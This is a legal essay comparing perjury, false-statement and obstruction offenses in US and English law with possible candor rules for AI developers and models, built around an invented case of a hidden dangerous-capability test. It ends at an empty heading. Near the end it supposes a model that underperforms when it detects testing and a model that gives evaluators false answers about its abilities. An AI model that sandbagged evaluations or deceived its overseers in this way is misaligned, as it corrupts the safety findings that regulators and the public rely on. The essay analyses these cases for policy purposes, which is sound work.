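# Obstruction, Perjury and False-Statement Offenses as a Template for AI Candor Rules

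## What perjury, false-statement and obstruction laws forbid

Perjury, false statements to officials and obstruction of justice are crimes against the process courts and governments use to find out facts. Most legal systems treat them as offenses in their own right. In US law, a trader who breaks a securities rule and then lies about it to an investigator has committed two offenses, and prosecutors can charge the lie even if they never prove the breach. The breach under investigation is called the underlying offense, and the lie is a cover-up offense. The term "cover-up offense" covers perjury (a knowingly false statement under oath about something that matters), false-statement offenses (knowingly telling a government body something untrue that matters to its work, with or without an oath) and obstruction (interfering with an inquiry or proceeding, for instance by destroying records or pressuring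 witnesses).

These offenses matter for AI because governments get much of their information about the dangers of an advanced model from the company that built it. The developer runs many of the tests, keeps the logs and writes the report. A legislator who wants developers to report honestly can borrow from centuries of experience with lying witnesses and dishonest filings. But the law developed around people who speak from memory about what they did and saw, and it is not obvious how much of it suits a company reporting on an AI model, or the model itself.

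An invented case makes the offenses easier to compare. A developer trains a new model and runs twelve tests of whether it can help a user with a hazardous task, such as producing a dangerous pathogen. Eleven tests show no such capability, but in the twelfth the model gives substantial help. The developer then files a report with its regulator that says "testing found no such capability". For now, the regulator is a US federal agency that can delay the model's release, and the employee who wrote the sentence knew about the twelfth test. The developer may have committed an underlying offense by breaking a safety rule when it built or released the model, but whether the sentence in the report is itself an offense is a separate question.

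### The unsworn report

The main federal false-statement offense does not require an oath, so it makes no difference that the employee swore nothing. The offense is in Section 1001 of Title 18, the part of the US Code that contains most federal crimes. The section, *Statements or entries generally*, applies to anyone who, in a matter within the jurisdiction of the executive, legislative or judicial branch, "knowingly and willfully" conceals a material fact by a trick, scheme or device, makes a materially false statement, or uses a document knowing it contains a materially false entry. The sentence in the developer's report fits the last two descriptions.

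Prosecutors who charge concealment must also prove a legal duty to disclose the fact, although the statute does not mention one. Doyle (2018) points this out in *False Statements and Perjury*, a survey for Congress's research service. A general ethical obligation is not enough. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to base a conviction on a federal employee's broad duty to report waste and fraud. If the developer had filed a report on other matters and left out its test results, the case would therefore depend on whether a specific rule required it to disclose them.

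A statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence the decision of the body that receives it, or is capable of doing so. The sentence easily qualifies, because the regulator decides on release partly by looking at what the model can do. Materiality depends on the statement's capacity to mislead when the speaker makes it, so nobody has to believe it. The offense would be complete even if an engineer had already sent the regulator the log of the twelfth test and the officials read the report knowing that it was false. Doyle quotes the First Circuit, the appeals court for most of New England, which thought it absurd to excuse a deliberate liar "merely because his interrogators were a step ahead of him".

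In *Rodgers* (1984) the Supreme Court read "within the jurisdiction" to mean an agency's official, authorized functions, as opposed to matters peripheral to its business. The speaker need not know that the matter is federal or, in most courts, address a federal official. Appeals courts have upheld charges over false pay applications to a local housing agency that distributed federal grants, false payroll reports to a state transport agency on a federally funded highway, and lies to a state deputy fire marshal working on a joint state and federal inquiry. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, takes a narrower view when the listener is a private company. In *Blankenship* (2004) it held that the section did not cover a misrepresentation to a private firm about a project under that firm's contract with the federal government.

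This matters for AI because the evaluator that tests a model for risks may be the developer's own staff, a private auditor or a government institute. Suppose the developer makes a false statement to a private auditor, who passes it on to the regulator in good faith. If federal rules required the audit, a prosecutor in most of the country could argue that the matter was within federal jurisdiction from the start. In the Eleventh Circuit, the defense would cite *Blankenship* to argue otherwise. If the developer had hired the auditor for its own purposes and no federal scheme was involved, Section 1001 would probably not apply to what it told the auditor.

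Congress also put two limits into the text. The first exempts what a party to a court case, or the party's lawyer, submits to the judge in that case, so the developer could repeat its sentence in a court brief without committing this particular crime. The second limits the section's reach in the legislature, where it covers only administrative filings and the investigations and reviews that a committee or other congressional office conducts under its own authority. A false letter answering a committee's investigation is therefore a crime, but a false remark on the same topic to a member of Congress at a reception generally is not.

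The offense is stricter than many people expect in two other ways. First, a simple false "no" is enough. Several lower courts used to excuse suspects who gave that answer to an incriminating question, but the Supreme Court rejected the exception in *Brogan* (1998). Second, correcting a knowing lie does not undo the crime, because Section 1001 contains no defense for taking it back. If the developer filed an amended report a week later that fully described the twelfth test, prosecutors might well decide not to pursue the matter, and the prompt correction could help show that the original error was innocent.

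Prosecutors can charge the company as well as the employee. Under the Dictionary Act, a statute of general definitions, "whoever" includes corporations unless the context indicates otherwise. A corporation is generally criminally liable for crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their authority and at least partly for its benefit. Prosecutors have won convictions against corporations under Section 1001.

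### The same sentence under oath

If the developer's head of testing repeats, under oath at a regulator's hearing, the report's claim that testing found no such capability, she commits perjury under Section 1621, the general federal perjury statute. The elements are an oath before a competent tribunal, officer or person; a federal law that authorizes the oath; and a willful statement on a material matter that the witness does not believe to be true. Materiality has the same meaning as for the unsworn report, and again the tribunal need not believe the witness.

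Perjury no longer requires a spoken oath. In 1976 Congress extended Section 1621 to written statements that a person signs "under penalty of perjury", and Section 1746 of Title 28 allows such a signature wherever federal law requires or permits a sworn written statement. A regulator with power to require sworn reports can therefore bring a developer's annual filing under the perjury statute by requiring a short declaration above the signature line, without a hearing or a notary. The declaration also ties the statement to a named person. That may matter more than the additional charge, because the author of an unsigned statement in a large company can be hard to find.

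Section 1621 is still difficult to use because an old common-law rule requires prosecutors to prove falsity by two independent witnesses, or by one witness and corroborating evidence. The rule guards against convicting someone on one person's word against another's. In the running case, the stored log of the twelfth test would probably supply the corroboration. Recanting is not a defense. Although "whoever" includes companies here too, Doyle finds that prosecutors rarely if ever convict a corporation of perjury.

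In 1970, Congress passed a second statute, Section 1623, to remove some of these obstacles for testimony in court. It covers false material declarations made under oath, or under penalty of perjury, in any proceeding before a federal court or grand jury (the citizens who decide whether to bring serious criminal charges) or in a proceeding "ancillary" to one. A deposition in a civil lawsuit counts as ancillary, but the Supreme Court held in *Dunn* (1979) that an interview in a lawyer's office to prepare for a hearing does not. Section 1623 drops the two-witness rule and uses "knowingly" instead of the more demanding "willfully".

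Section 1623 also covers witnesses who contradict themselves. If the head of testing swears to a grand jury in March that no test showed any help, and swears at a trial in June that one test did, prosecutors need not prove which statement was false. They need two material statements under oath, both recent enough to charge, that cannot both be true. She has a defense if she believed each statement when she made it. Such a change of belief is quite plausible when the testimony is about a model's abilities, because a later analysis of the same logs can change an expert's mind.

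A witness can also escape prosecution under Section 1623 by admitting the falsehood in the same continuous proceeding, provided that the lie has not yet substantially affected the proceeding and that its exposure is not already evident. Most appeals courts deny the defense if either condition fails. So a witness who corrects herself early, before anyone has found the log, is safe from this charge. Oddly, the employee who filed the unsworn report and then corrected it has no equivalent protection under Section 1001, even though a lie under oath is supposed to be more serious.

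Both perjury statutes require a statement to be false. They don't cover a sworn answer that is literally true but misleading, which leaves room for misleading but carefully worded reports about AI tests.

### The deleted test logs

In another version of the case, the developer makes no statement, but an engineer deletes the log of the twelfth test. Obstruction law covers this through several overlapping statutes, which Congress passed at different times for different problems. The Congressional Research Service's *Obstruction of Justice* (2014) defines the subject as the frustration of governmental purposes "by violence, corruption, destruction of evidence, or deceit", and counts six general provisions and many special ones. Four sections matter most for lost records, and they differ mainly in how far an official inquiry must have advanced by the time of the deletion.

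| Section of Title 18 | What must exist at the time | What the person must do | When the engineer deletes the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1503 | A pending federal court proceeding that the person knows about | Corruptly try to influence or impede the administration of justice | After a court has ordered the developer to produce it |
| 1505 | A pending proceeding before a federal agency, or a congressional inquiry, that the person knows about | Corruptly try to influence or impede it | After the regulator has opened a formal proceeding on the model |
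| 1512(c) | An official proceeding, which may still lie in the future | Corruptly destroy, alter or conceal evidence for it, otherwise impair that evidence, or try to | When the engineer foresees a grand jury |
| 1519 | No proceeding; an investigation in prospect is enough | Knowingly destroy, alter, conceal or falsify a record, document or tangible object, meaning to impede the investigation | On the day of the test, in case the regulator ever asks |

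None of these offenses involves an oath, and none depends on a successful deception. Sections 1503 and 1505 apply to a person who "endeavors" to obstruct, and Section 1512(c) expressly covers attempts. Section 1519 also applies when the obstruction fails, but the defendant must actually have destroyed, concealed or otherwise tampered with the record. The Ninth Circuit's *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, a model jury instruction, gives the example of *Katakis* (2015). The defendant meant to delete incriminating emails, but the government could not prove that he had done so, and the court held that moving emails into a "deleted items" folder was not concealment. By that reasoning, an engineer who drags the twelfth log into a recycle bin, where the next investigator finds it, has not committed the Section 1519 offense. If she foresaw an official proceeding, she may well have attempted the offense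 in Section 1512(c).

Section 1503 covers only conduct aimed at a court, so a lie to an investigator may be too remote to count. In *Aguilar* (1995) the Supreme Court overturned the obstruction conviction of a judge who had lied to FBI agents while a grand jury was sitting, because prosecutors had not shown that the agents would pass his statements on to the grand jury. Section 1505 depends on what counts as a "proceeding" before an agency. In *Kelley* (1994) the federal appeals court in Washington held that an inspector general's investigation qualified, since the investigators could issue subpoenas and compel sworn testimony. An AI regulator that lacked such powers and only read the reports developers sent in would have a weaker argument that its review was a proceeding.

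The phrase "official proceeding" in Section 1512 raises the same difficulty. Congress defined it to include a proceeding before a federal agency that is "authorized by law", but a number of courts have required something more formal than an investigation, as the Congressional Research Service's *Fischer v. United States* (2024) explains. The proceeding need not have begun, but Doyle's *Obstruction of Justice* notes that the Supreme Court still required some connection to one in the *Arthur Andersen* case (2005). Under the neighboring subsection, on persuading other people to destroy documents, prosecutors had to show that the defendant acted with a possible official proceeding in mind. Appeals courts apply a similar test to Section 1512(c).

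Section 1519 is broader, which makes it the natural charge for deleted test logs. The U.S. Code's *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy* (2011) covers the investigation or "proper administration" of any matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, and acts in contemplation of such a matter. The engineer need not know that the matter is federal, but she must intend to impede, obstruct or influence it. No one is guilty if a server erases all logs after ninety days under a storage policy that nobody adopted with an inquiry in mind. A manager might be guilty if he is told that the regulator has begun asking about the twelfth test and lets the policy run because it will remove the log in time, but a prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that letting a machine delete a file amounts to destroying it.

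The section also covers falsification, which overlaps with the false-statement offense. An engineer who keeps the twelfth log but changes its result from "substantial help" to "no help" has falsified a record. The employee who wrote the false sentence in the report to the regulator has arguably done so too. Prosecutors can therefore charge the same act as a false statement, with a maximum of five years in prison, or as falsification of a record, with a maximum of twenty.

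### Yates, Fischer and digital evidence

Sections 1512(c) and 1519 both date from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Congress passed the act after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting fraud and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, destroyed documents on a large scale. The law then made it a crime to persuade someone else to shred documents, but it had a gap for a person who shredded them alone. Congress filled the gap with broad language. The Supreme Court has since narrowed each section once, both times because prosecutors had applied it to conduct far removed from corporate records.

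In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court reversed John Yates's conviction under Section 1519 for destroying a "tangible object" by five votes to four. An officer who inspected Yates's boat in the Gulf of Mexico had found undersized red grouper and told him to keep them aside until he reached port. Crew members threw the fish overboard on Yates's instructions. Justice Ginsburg, writing for four justices, held that a tangible object in this section must be "one used to record or preserve information". Justice Alito supplied the fifth vote on narrower grounds. Justice Kagan wrote for the dissenters that a fish is a tangible object and that Congress had reason to protect every kind of physical evidence.

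*Yates* doesn't affect test logs, because a log is a record whether it is kept on a server or on paper. It does limit how Section 1519 applies to physical evidence from a test. If the twelfth test had ended with a volunteer making a sample in a laboratory on the model's advice, and the staff had poured the sample down the drain, Section 1519 would no longer apply to the sample. Prosecutors would need some other offense or Section 1512(c), which covers any "other object" but requires a connection to an official proceeding.

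The model's own files fall between the log and the sample. They mainly contain its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Suppose the developer keeps the log but deletes the version of the weights that gave the dangerous answers, so that no evaluator can repeat the test. The defense would argue that the weights are a product, like the fish, and that nobody made them to record anything. The prosecution would answer that a disk is an object used to preserve information and that the weights are the information on it. The wording of *Yates* seems to favor the prosecution, but the prosecution's argument would cover every piece of software, so the Court's limit would mean little for a software company. A legislature that wants evaluators to be able to rerun tests would do better to name model weights in the statute than to rely on analogy.

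*Fischer v. United States* (2024) arose from the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The first half of Section 1512(c) covers anyone who destroys, alters or conceals a record, document or other object to keep it from an official proceeding. The second half covers anyone who "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes" such a proceeding. Joseph Fischer had allegedly joined the crowd and pushed against police, and prosecutors charged him under the second half, arguing that it covered every form of obstruction. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. Chief Justice Roberts held that the government must show that the defendant impaired, or tried to impair, the availability or integrity of things for use in the proceeding. He read "otherwise" as limited by the examples before it, because a broader reading would make the first half of the subsection and much of the rest of obstruction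 law redundant. He also feared that the broader reading would expose activists and lobbyists to decades in prison.

Justice Barrett, joined in dissent by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, took "otherwise" to mean "in a different manner". She argued that Congress deliberately wrote a very broad provision, and that the requirement that a person act "corruptly" already protected honest lobbyists. The majority accepted that the text could have more than one meaning and chose the reading it found most plausible.

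*Fischer* leaves the section well suited to digital evidence. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Limits Scope Of Sarbanes-Oxley’s Prohibition On Obstructing Official Proceedings* (2024), a law firm's alert to clients, the second half still covers false evidence, witness testimony and "intangible information". Weights and logs therefore qualify whether or not a file counts as tangible. A developer would also be supplying false evidence if, in a formal proceeding, it gave the regulator a weakened copy of its model to test and passed it off as the real one. The section no longer covers obstruction that doesn't affect evidence. If employees blocked inspectors at the door of a data center, prosecutors would have to turn to Section 1505, which is not limited to evidence. It is less clear how the section would apply to a developer that cut off the evaluators' access to the model halfway through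 the tests. The model would still exist, but it would not be available to the people who needed it, and the Court used the word "availability".

### The English counterparts

English law reaches similar results with fewer statutes. Under section 1 of the Perjury Act 1911, a sworn witness in a judicial proceeding commits perjury by willfully making a material statement that he knows to be false or does not believe to be true. Section 2 deals with oaths outside court. Section 5, the closest match to the developer's report, covers knowingly and willfully false statements made without an oath in statutory declarations and in reports, returns, certificates and other documents that an Act of Parliament authorizes or requires. If an Act obliged AI developers to report their test results, section 5 would cover the sentence "testing found no such capability" without a new offense. England has no single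 equivalent of Section 1001 that covers any material lie in any government matter, so liability often depends on whether Parliament has called for the document. Like the general perjury statute in the United States, the Act bars conviction when the only evidence of falsity is one witness's testimony.

The main English offense that covers deleting logs is perverting the course of justice, which judges developed and Parliament has never put into statute. A person commits it by doing something that tends to pervert the course of public justice and intending that result, even if the attempt fails. Courts require a positive act, so merely failing to come forward is not an offense, and they take the course of justice to include criminal investigations as well as trials. An engineer who wiped the twelfth log to defeat a police inquiry would be guilty. The charge would be much more doubtful if she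 wiped it to mislead a regulator in a routine review, with no prospect of court proceedings.

### From these offenses to an AI candor rule

An AI candor rule is any rule that requires AI developers or AI systems to be truthful with those who oversee them. Developers are the more familiar case because they are companies, with employees who know things, sign documents and can go to prison. Section 1001 already binds them when they make statements to a federal agency. A new rule could cover statements to private evaluators and others whom the existing offenses cover poorly. It could also require a named officer to sign the test results, or require the developer to keep its logs and weights for a fixed time.

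Suppose all twelve tests find no sign of the capability, and the developer reports this in good faith, but the model gave useless answers only because it had picked up signs that it was being tested. Outside the tests, it helps readily. The developer's statement about the capability is then wrong in substance, though no one at the company has lied. None of the offenses above covers what the model did. The Dictionary Act's list of who counts as "whoever" is open-ended, but every entry is a human being or an association of human beings, and fines and prison terms presuppose a defendant with money or liberty to lose. A candor rule for AI systems would instead have to work through how developers train and test their models and through the conditions placed on the models' use.

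## Why the law treats the lie as a separate wrong

Suppose the twelfth test revealed nothing illegal. No rule limits the model's capabilities, and the regulator would have allowed the release after a short delay for extra safeguards. Stating that "testing found no such capability" is still a crime under Section 1001, but it is less obvious why it should be. A legislator drafting an AI candor rule first has to decide why such a lie should be punished, because the reason affects which lies the rule should cover and whom it should bind.

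### The argument from enforcement

The main justification concerns the enforcement of other laws. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A rule restrains people only if the authorities can find out when someone breaks it.
2. To find out, the authorities depend on information held by the people whom the rule binds.
3. A lie to investigators weakens the enforcement of every rule that depends on such information.
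4. The lie therefore does a harm of its own, distinct from the harm of any breach it hides.

The first premise is too strong as a general claim about human behavior, since many people obey rules that nobody enforces. The argument requires only that some people would disobey and that their competitors would notice them getting away with it.

In criminal investigations, the authorities depend heavily on the people they investigate. In *United States v. Mandujano* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court dealt with a San Antonio bartender who had taken $650 from an undercover officer to buy heroin and returned an hour later with the money but no drugs. About six weeks later, prosecutors investigating the local drug trade called him before a grand jury. He denied discussing a heroin sale with anyone in the past year, and they charged him with perjury. The lower courts suppressed his testimony because nobody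 had given him the full warnings that police must give a suspect in custody, but the Supreme Court reversed.

Chief Justice Burger, writing for four justices, reasoned that the people who know about organized crime are often criminals themselves, so a grand jury that questioned only blameless witnesses would learn little. A subpoena and the threat of contempt can make a witness appear and talk, but they can't make him tell the truth. Burger wrote that Congress punishes false answers because "in no other way can criminal conduct be flushed into the open". Justices Brennan and Marshall thought he gave too little weight to the right against self-incrimination, but they agreed that a witness entitled to refuse an answer may not give a false one instead.

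Lies also take up investigators' time, even when they deceive no one. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *ABF Freight System, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1994), Justice Stevens, quoting an older decision, wrote that a tribunal that hears deliberate falsehoods suffers the "disadvantage, hindrance, and delay of ultimately extracting the truth" through cross-examination or outside investigation.

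That harms only one inquiry, whereas the third premise is that lying damages every rule that depends on the same kind of information. Once a regulator learns that developers lie to it freely, it has to check all their reports, including the honest ones, and its staff have less time for everything else. This general damage comes from widespread lying, and a single false report adds only a little to it. The argument therefore explains why a legislature should have a false-statement offense better than it explains how much blame a particular liar deserves.

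The argument also does not cover most lies, because most do not interfere with anyone's official work. The Supreme Court relied on that difference in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), when it struck down a federal law against falsely claiming military decorations. Xavier Alvarez, a board member of a California water district, had told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. Justice Kennedy, writing for four of the six justices in the majority, held that the First Amendment protected even this lie. He set perjury apart because it "threatens the integrity of judgments that are the basis of the legal system". Justice Breyer, who concurred, noted that laws against unsworn lies to officials usually reach only lies likely to interfere with a government department's work. By this reasoning, a US candor rule for AI developers is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge when it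 covers test reports to a regulator than when it covers a chief executive's boasts on a podcast.

### Insult, guilt and convenience

Judges often sound offended when they condemn perjury, and some treat the insult to the court as the main harm. *ABF Freight* shows how this view differs from the enforcement argument. Michael Manso, a dockworker in Albuquerque, arrived nearly an hour late and told his employer that his car had overheated on the highway. He said his wife had picked him up and a deputy sheriff had then stopped them for speeding. A plant manager drove out to look for the car and could not find it, and the deputy said Manso had been alone. The company fired him for lateness. Manso complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that polices unfair treatment of union members, and repeated the story under oath.

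The Board accepted that Manso had lied, but found that the company had used his lateness as a pretext to punish him for an earlier union dispute. It ordered the company to take him back with back pay, and the Supreme Court upheld the order. Stevens called false testimony in a formal proceeding "intolerable", but he saw no fault in the Board's view that the reason for Manso's lateness was irrelevant to the company's motive. He added that the hearing judge had also disbelieved several company witnesses, and that a flat rule against helping liars might distract the Board from its main task with side disputes about credibility.

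Justice Kennedy joined that opinion but wrote separately that "the gravest consequence of lying under oath is the affront to the law itself". Justice Scalia, with Justice O'Connor, thought the Board's indifference to the perjury dishonored the courts as well as the agency, and he would have preferred it to deny Manso his job. Their irritation makes sense if the harm of perjury is mainly an insult, because Manso insulted the tribunal as much as any perjurer does. But his lie did little harm to enforcement, since it misled nobody and concerned a point that did not affect the outcome. Stevens's worry about side disputes also concerns enforcement, because an agency that pursues every lie has less time for the violations it exists to stop.

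The two views also lead to different AI candor rules. The insult view gives little reason to punish a developer for lying to a private auditor, because the auditor has no sovereign dignity to offend. The enforcement view gives a good reason to punish that lie whenever a regulator relies on the auditor's findings.

A third explanation is that lying is morally wrong and the criminal law punishes the wrong. Stuart Green, a criminal-law scholar who looks for the moral content of regulatory and white-collar offenses, examined these crimes in *Uncovering the Cover-Up Crimes* (2005). A moral explanation fits ordinary judgments about degrees of blame. A frightened suspect who denies guilt on his own doorstep seems less blameworthy than an executive who spends a week composing a false report, although both have made a material false statement. The enforcement argument does not easily explain that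 difference, because the suspect's lie may do more damage to the inquiry. But moral guilt cannot be the whole explanation, since the law does not punish most lies, including Alvarez's. Interference with official work is the obvious candidate for what distinguishes the lies it does punish.

The least flattering explanation is that prosecutors find these offenses convenient. *Al Capone's Revenge* (Richman and Stuntz, 2005) examines cases in which prosecutors suspect a person of one crime but charge a less serious one that is easier to prove. Federal prosecutors convicted Capone, the Chicago gangster, of failing to pay income tax because they could not easily prove the bootlegging, bribery and murder. Richman and Stuntz group perjury, obstruction and false statements with tax evasion. People commit all of these crimes far more often than prosecutors charge them, and no budget would allow full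 enforcement, but more people would lie if prosecutors never brought a case. Charging the liars whom investigators happen to catch while looking for something worse takes few resources, and it carries less risk of injustice because the defendants are often guilty of something else.

Ellen Podgor's *White Collar Shortcuts* (2018) argues that legislation makes shortcuts for prosecutors possible when it simplifies what they must prove, and notes that new white-collar statutes often contain no state-of-mind requirement. This last criticism would apply to a law that made every inaccurate AI test report a crime, whatever its author believed, but it does not apply to Section 1001, which requires a knowing and willful lie.

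Convenience explains when prosecutors charge a lie better than it explains why the lie is a crime. Capone's tax evasion had nothing to do with his murders, but a lie to investigators may be the reason they cannot prove the main crime. If prosecutors could never charge the lie in that situation, the most successful liars would be the safest from punishment. In such cases, both convenience and the enforcement argument support charging the lie.

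Richman and Stuntz do identify a real harm, which falls on the public more than on the defendant. Voters learn from a murder conviction that someone committed a murder and that the police solved it. They can't be sure of either when the conviction is for a lesser crime. The warning to other criminals is also less clear. They may have learned from Capone's case that they should stay out of the newspapers and pretend to pay their taxes. The same could happen with AI. If prosecutors charged the developer only over its sentence about the tests, the public would learn that the company had lied, but might never learn whether the model was dangerous or whether the regulator should have stopped it. Other developers might conclude that they should word their reports more carefully. A regulator could reduce this harm by publishing its findings on the twelfth test whether or not prosecutors charged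 anyone over the report.

### A lie that hides no crime

Critics of cover-up charges often cite defendants whom prosecutors never charged with an underlying offense. Martha Stewart, the businesswoman and television host, sold her shares in the drug company ImClone in December 2001, a day before bad news about its main product became public. She told investigators that she and her broker had already agreed to sell if the price fell below $60. In 2004 a jury convicted her of conspiracy, obstruction and false statements. Prosecutors had not charged her with insider trading, although that suspicion had started the inquiry, and the judge threw out a separate charge of securities fraud.

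In 2007 a jury convicted Lewis Libby, former chief of staff to Vice President Dick Cheney, of obstruction, perjury and making a false statement about his conversations with reporters. Investigators had been trying to find out who told reporters that Valerie Plame was a CIA officer. Nobody was charged with the leak itself, although another official, Richard Armitage, had already admitted to investigators that he was a source for the column that first named her.

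The absence of a charge does not show the absence of an offense. This is one reply to the objection that, if neither defendant hid a crime, neither lie weakened the enforcement of any law. The Securities and Exchange Commission brought a civil insider-trading case against Stewart, which she settled in 2006 without admitting wrongdoing. Patrick Fitzgerald, the special prosecutor in the Libby case, made a more general point when he compared obstruction to throwing sand in an umpire's eyes. Whether a leak is criminal may depend on what the leaker knew and intended. If the leaker misleads an investigator about those facts, the investigator cannot tell whether a crime took place.

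This reply works because investigators have to clear people as well as catch them. A finding of "no violation" is useful only if it is true, and a lie undermines either kind of finding. The reply is weaker when investigators already have the answer from someone else. Armitage's admission settled who had spoken to the columnist but not what Libby had told other reporters, so Libby's lies still affected an open question, though a narrower one than the public debate suggested.

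The case against the developer that broke no rule is similar, but stronger in one respect, because a regulator may use test reports to decide what the rules should be. If the report had disclosed the twelfth test, officials might have asked other developers to run it, or set a limit on the capability where none existed. Courts usually apply the enforcement argument to rules that are already in place and that someone may be breaking, but where governments are still deciding which rules to have, a false report can do harm before there is anything to enforce.

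### A lie that the investigator already knows is false

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Brogan v. United States* (1998) concerned a denial that could not have fooled the agents who heard it. James Brogan, a union officer, had accepted cash from JRD Management, a real estate company whose employees his union represented. In October 1993, agents from the Labor Department and the Internal Revenue Service came to his home and told him that if he wished to cooperate, he should have a lawyer contact the prosecutor. He then agreed to answer some questions. When they asked if he had received any cash or gifts from JRD, he said "no". The agents told him that a search of JRD's headquarters had turned up records showing otherwise, and that lying to federal agents was a crime, but he did not change his answer. A jury convicted him of taking the payments and of making a false statement.

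His defense used the enforcement argument to limit the offense. His lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that Congress had passed the statute to keep deception from perverting the work of government departments. A bare denial of guilt does not pervert that work, the lawyer argued, so the statute should not cover it.

Justice Scalia rejected both steps. He wrote that the text covers "any" false statement, whether or not it perverts a government function. He also thought a false denial does pervert one, since the purpose of an investigation is to uncover the truth. He would not exempt a lie that nobody believes. It would be "exceedingly strange," he said, if the crime depended on how gullible the investigator was or how persuasive the liar was.

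Scalia's answer is convincing as a rule for judging liars, who usually don't know what the investigator has found. Brogan did not know about the search when he said "no", so he took the same risk of misleading the inquiry as someone whose records had not been found. Drunk-driving laws work on the same principle, since a driver breaks them even if he gets home without hitting anyone.

The enforcement argument assumes that investigators depend on what the liar knows, but the investigators who questioned Brogan in his living room did not. His conviction rests instead on the danger of lies in general and on the value of a rule that people can follow without guessing what evidence an investigator already has. Those are respectable reasons, but they support severe punishment less strongly than the actual misdirection of an inquiry would.

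### An investigator who asks only to create an offense

Justice Ginsburg agreed that the words of the statute covered Brogan's "no" and voted to uphold his conviction, but her concurrence is the best-known criticism of the offense. She worried that an investigator who suspects someone of an earlier wrong but cannot make a case for it might create a new crime by surprising the suspect with a question and waiting for a false denial. An essay in the online magazine Merion West sums up her fear as agents having authority to "generate felonies" in informal encounters. Ginsburg also pointed out that the Justice Department had its own policy against charging suspects who merely deny guilt.

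Scalia replied for the majority that Brogan had not produced evidence of widespread abuse and that such complaints should go to Congress. Justice Souter joined the rest of the majority opinion but not this reply, and agreed with Ginsburg that Congress should examine the risks of such a broad statute. Justices Stevens and Breyer dissented.

Courts usually tell people in Brogan's position that they could have stayed silent. In *Mandujano*, Burger wrote that the bartender could have invoked his privilege at any stage, "but perjury was not a permissible option". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury And False Declarations Before Grand Jury Or Court*, an archived page of guidance for federal prosecutors, quotes a similar line from *Wong* (1977): "lying is not a way to challenge the Government's right to ask questions". The Supreme Court has applied this principle strictly. It upheld the conviction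 of Bryson, a union officer, for falsely stating in an affidavit that he was not a Communist, although he argued that the law had forced him either to lie or to incriminate himself.

Lower courts have occasionally refused to uphold a perjury conviction when the questioner had no authority to ask. In *Brown* (1957), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the Midwest, overturned a perjury conviction because a Nebraska grand jury had gone on what the court called a "roving commission" outside its lawful powers. Burger mentioned that case and several like it in a footnote to *Mandujano* without deciding whether they were right.

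The right to stay silent is a good answer when a witness has a lawyer beside him but a weaker one when two agents visit a man at home. It also does not address Ginsburg's main point. If investigators already have the information and ask only in the hope of a lie, the government does not depend on the reply, so the enforcement argument gives them no reason to ask. A prosecutor could still argue that the threat of punishment must be general to work, but that supports keeping the offense and does not justify using it to set traps.

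Ginsburg's worry matters less for the developer's report. A company that files a scheduled written report isn't taken by surprise and has time to check its records and consult lawyers. The worry matters more if a regulator's staff call a junior engineer at night to ask about a test whose log they have already read. A candor rule could address this by applying criminal penalties only to written answers, or by requiring officials to warn people before an interview that a false answer is a crime. Either version would still cover the developer's written statement.

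### How far the argument holds for AI

The premise that rules work only when breaches can be detected holds at least as strongly for dangerous AI capabilities as for most regulated activities. An inspector can measure a factory's excess pollution in the river afterward, but a model that can help someone produce a pathogen may leave no such trace until someone uses it to do so, when it is too late to prevent the harm. A regulator that wants to act before release therefore needs to know what tests of the model showed.

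How much it depends on the developer to find out varies with the fact in question.

| What the regulator wants to know | How it could find out without the developer's word | What a lie could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the released product helps with the task when an ordinary user asks | Test the product | Waste some of the evaluators' time |
| Whether the model helps when experts work hard to draw the capability out | Run its own tests with skilled staff and deep access | Steer the evaluators toward the wrong tests |
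| What happened in the twelfth test | Read a preserved log | Keep anyone from looking for the log |
| Whether staff ran a thirteenth test and never recorded it | Persuade an employee to come forward | Hide the test completely |

The enforcement argument is strongest at the bottom of the table. A legislator with limited resources might therefore concentrate penalties on false statements about which tests the developer ran and how, because those facts are the hardest for outsiders to reconstruct. Outsiders can more easily expose a false claim about how a public product behaves.

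The premise that one lie weakens many rules also fits AI fairly well. Different officials may use the same test report to decide on release, plan for emergencies and choose what to examine in the next company's model. Few companies train the largest models, which weakens Richman and Stuntz's assumption that prosecutors can enforce false-statement offenses only now and then. A regulator that receives a few dozen important reports a year could check a large share of them and would have less need to make an example of the most famous company.

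The choice among explanations matters most when the rule concerns the AI system itself. Suppose a model gives evaluators false answers about its own abilities. It is doubtful that the model can insult a regulator or bear moral guilt, and prosecutors cannot charge it, so three of the four explanations for cover-up offenses fail here. The enforcement argument still applies because it does not require a guilty speaker. If evaluators rely on the false answers, their findings will be wrong, and every decision based on those findings will suffer just as it would if an employee had lied. That is a reason to require developers to look for such behavior and prevent it.

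Outside testing weakens the argument but does not remove it. If a government institute ran all twelve tests itself, on the same model and with the same skill, the developer's false sentence would mislead nobody for long, like Brogan's "no" after the search of JRD's headquarters. But outside tests can easily miss something. An evaluator that reran four of the twelve tests, chosen at random, would include the revealing one only a third of the time, even with the full list. That test might also have used an unusual method that outsiders would not think to try. Eleven reassuring results from the institute would then agree with the developer's report and make the lie more believable.

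Preserved logs are better evidence of the twelfth test because they record what happened, provided that the developer could not edit them. If an independent custodian receives a copy of every test log as the developer creates it, regulators can check the report against the logs, and a false report does much less damage than it would if the developer held the only copy. It can still do some damage, because a large developer may produce more logs than officials can read, and they will use the report to decide where to look. The custodian's copy would also make the lie easier to prove, which affects how heavily the law needs to punish it. As regulators came to rely more on the logs than on the report, the most damaging deception would be to falsify a log entry or run a test on a machine outside the logging system.

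## How heavily the lie should be punished

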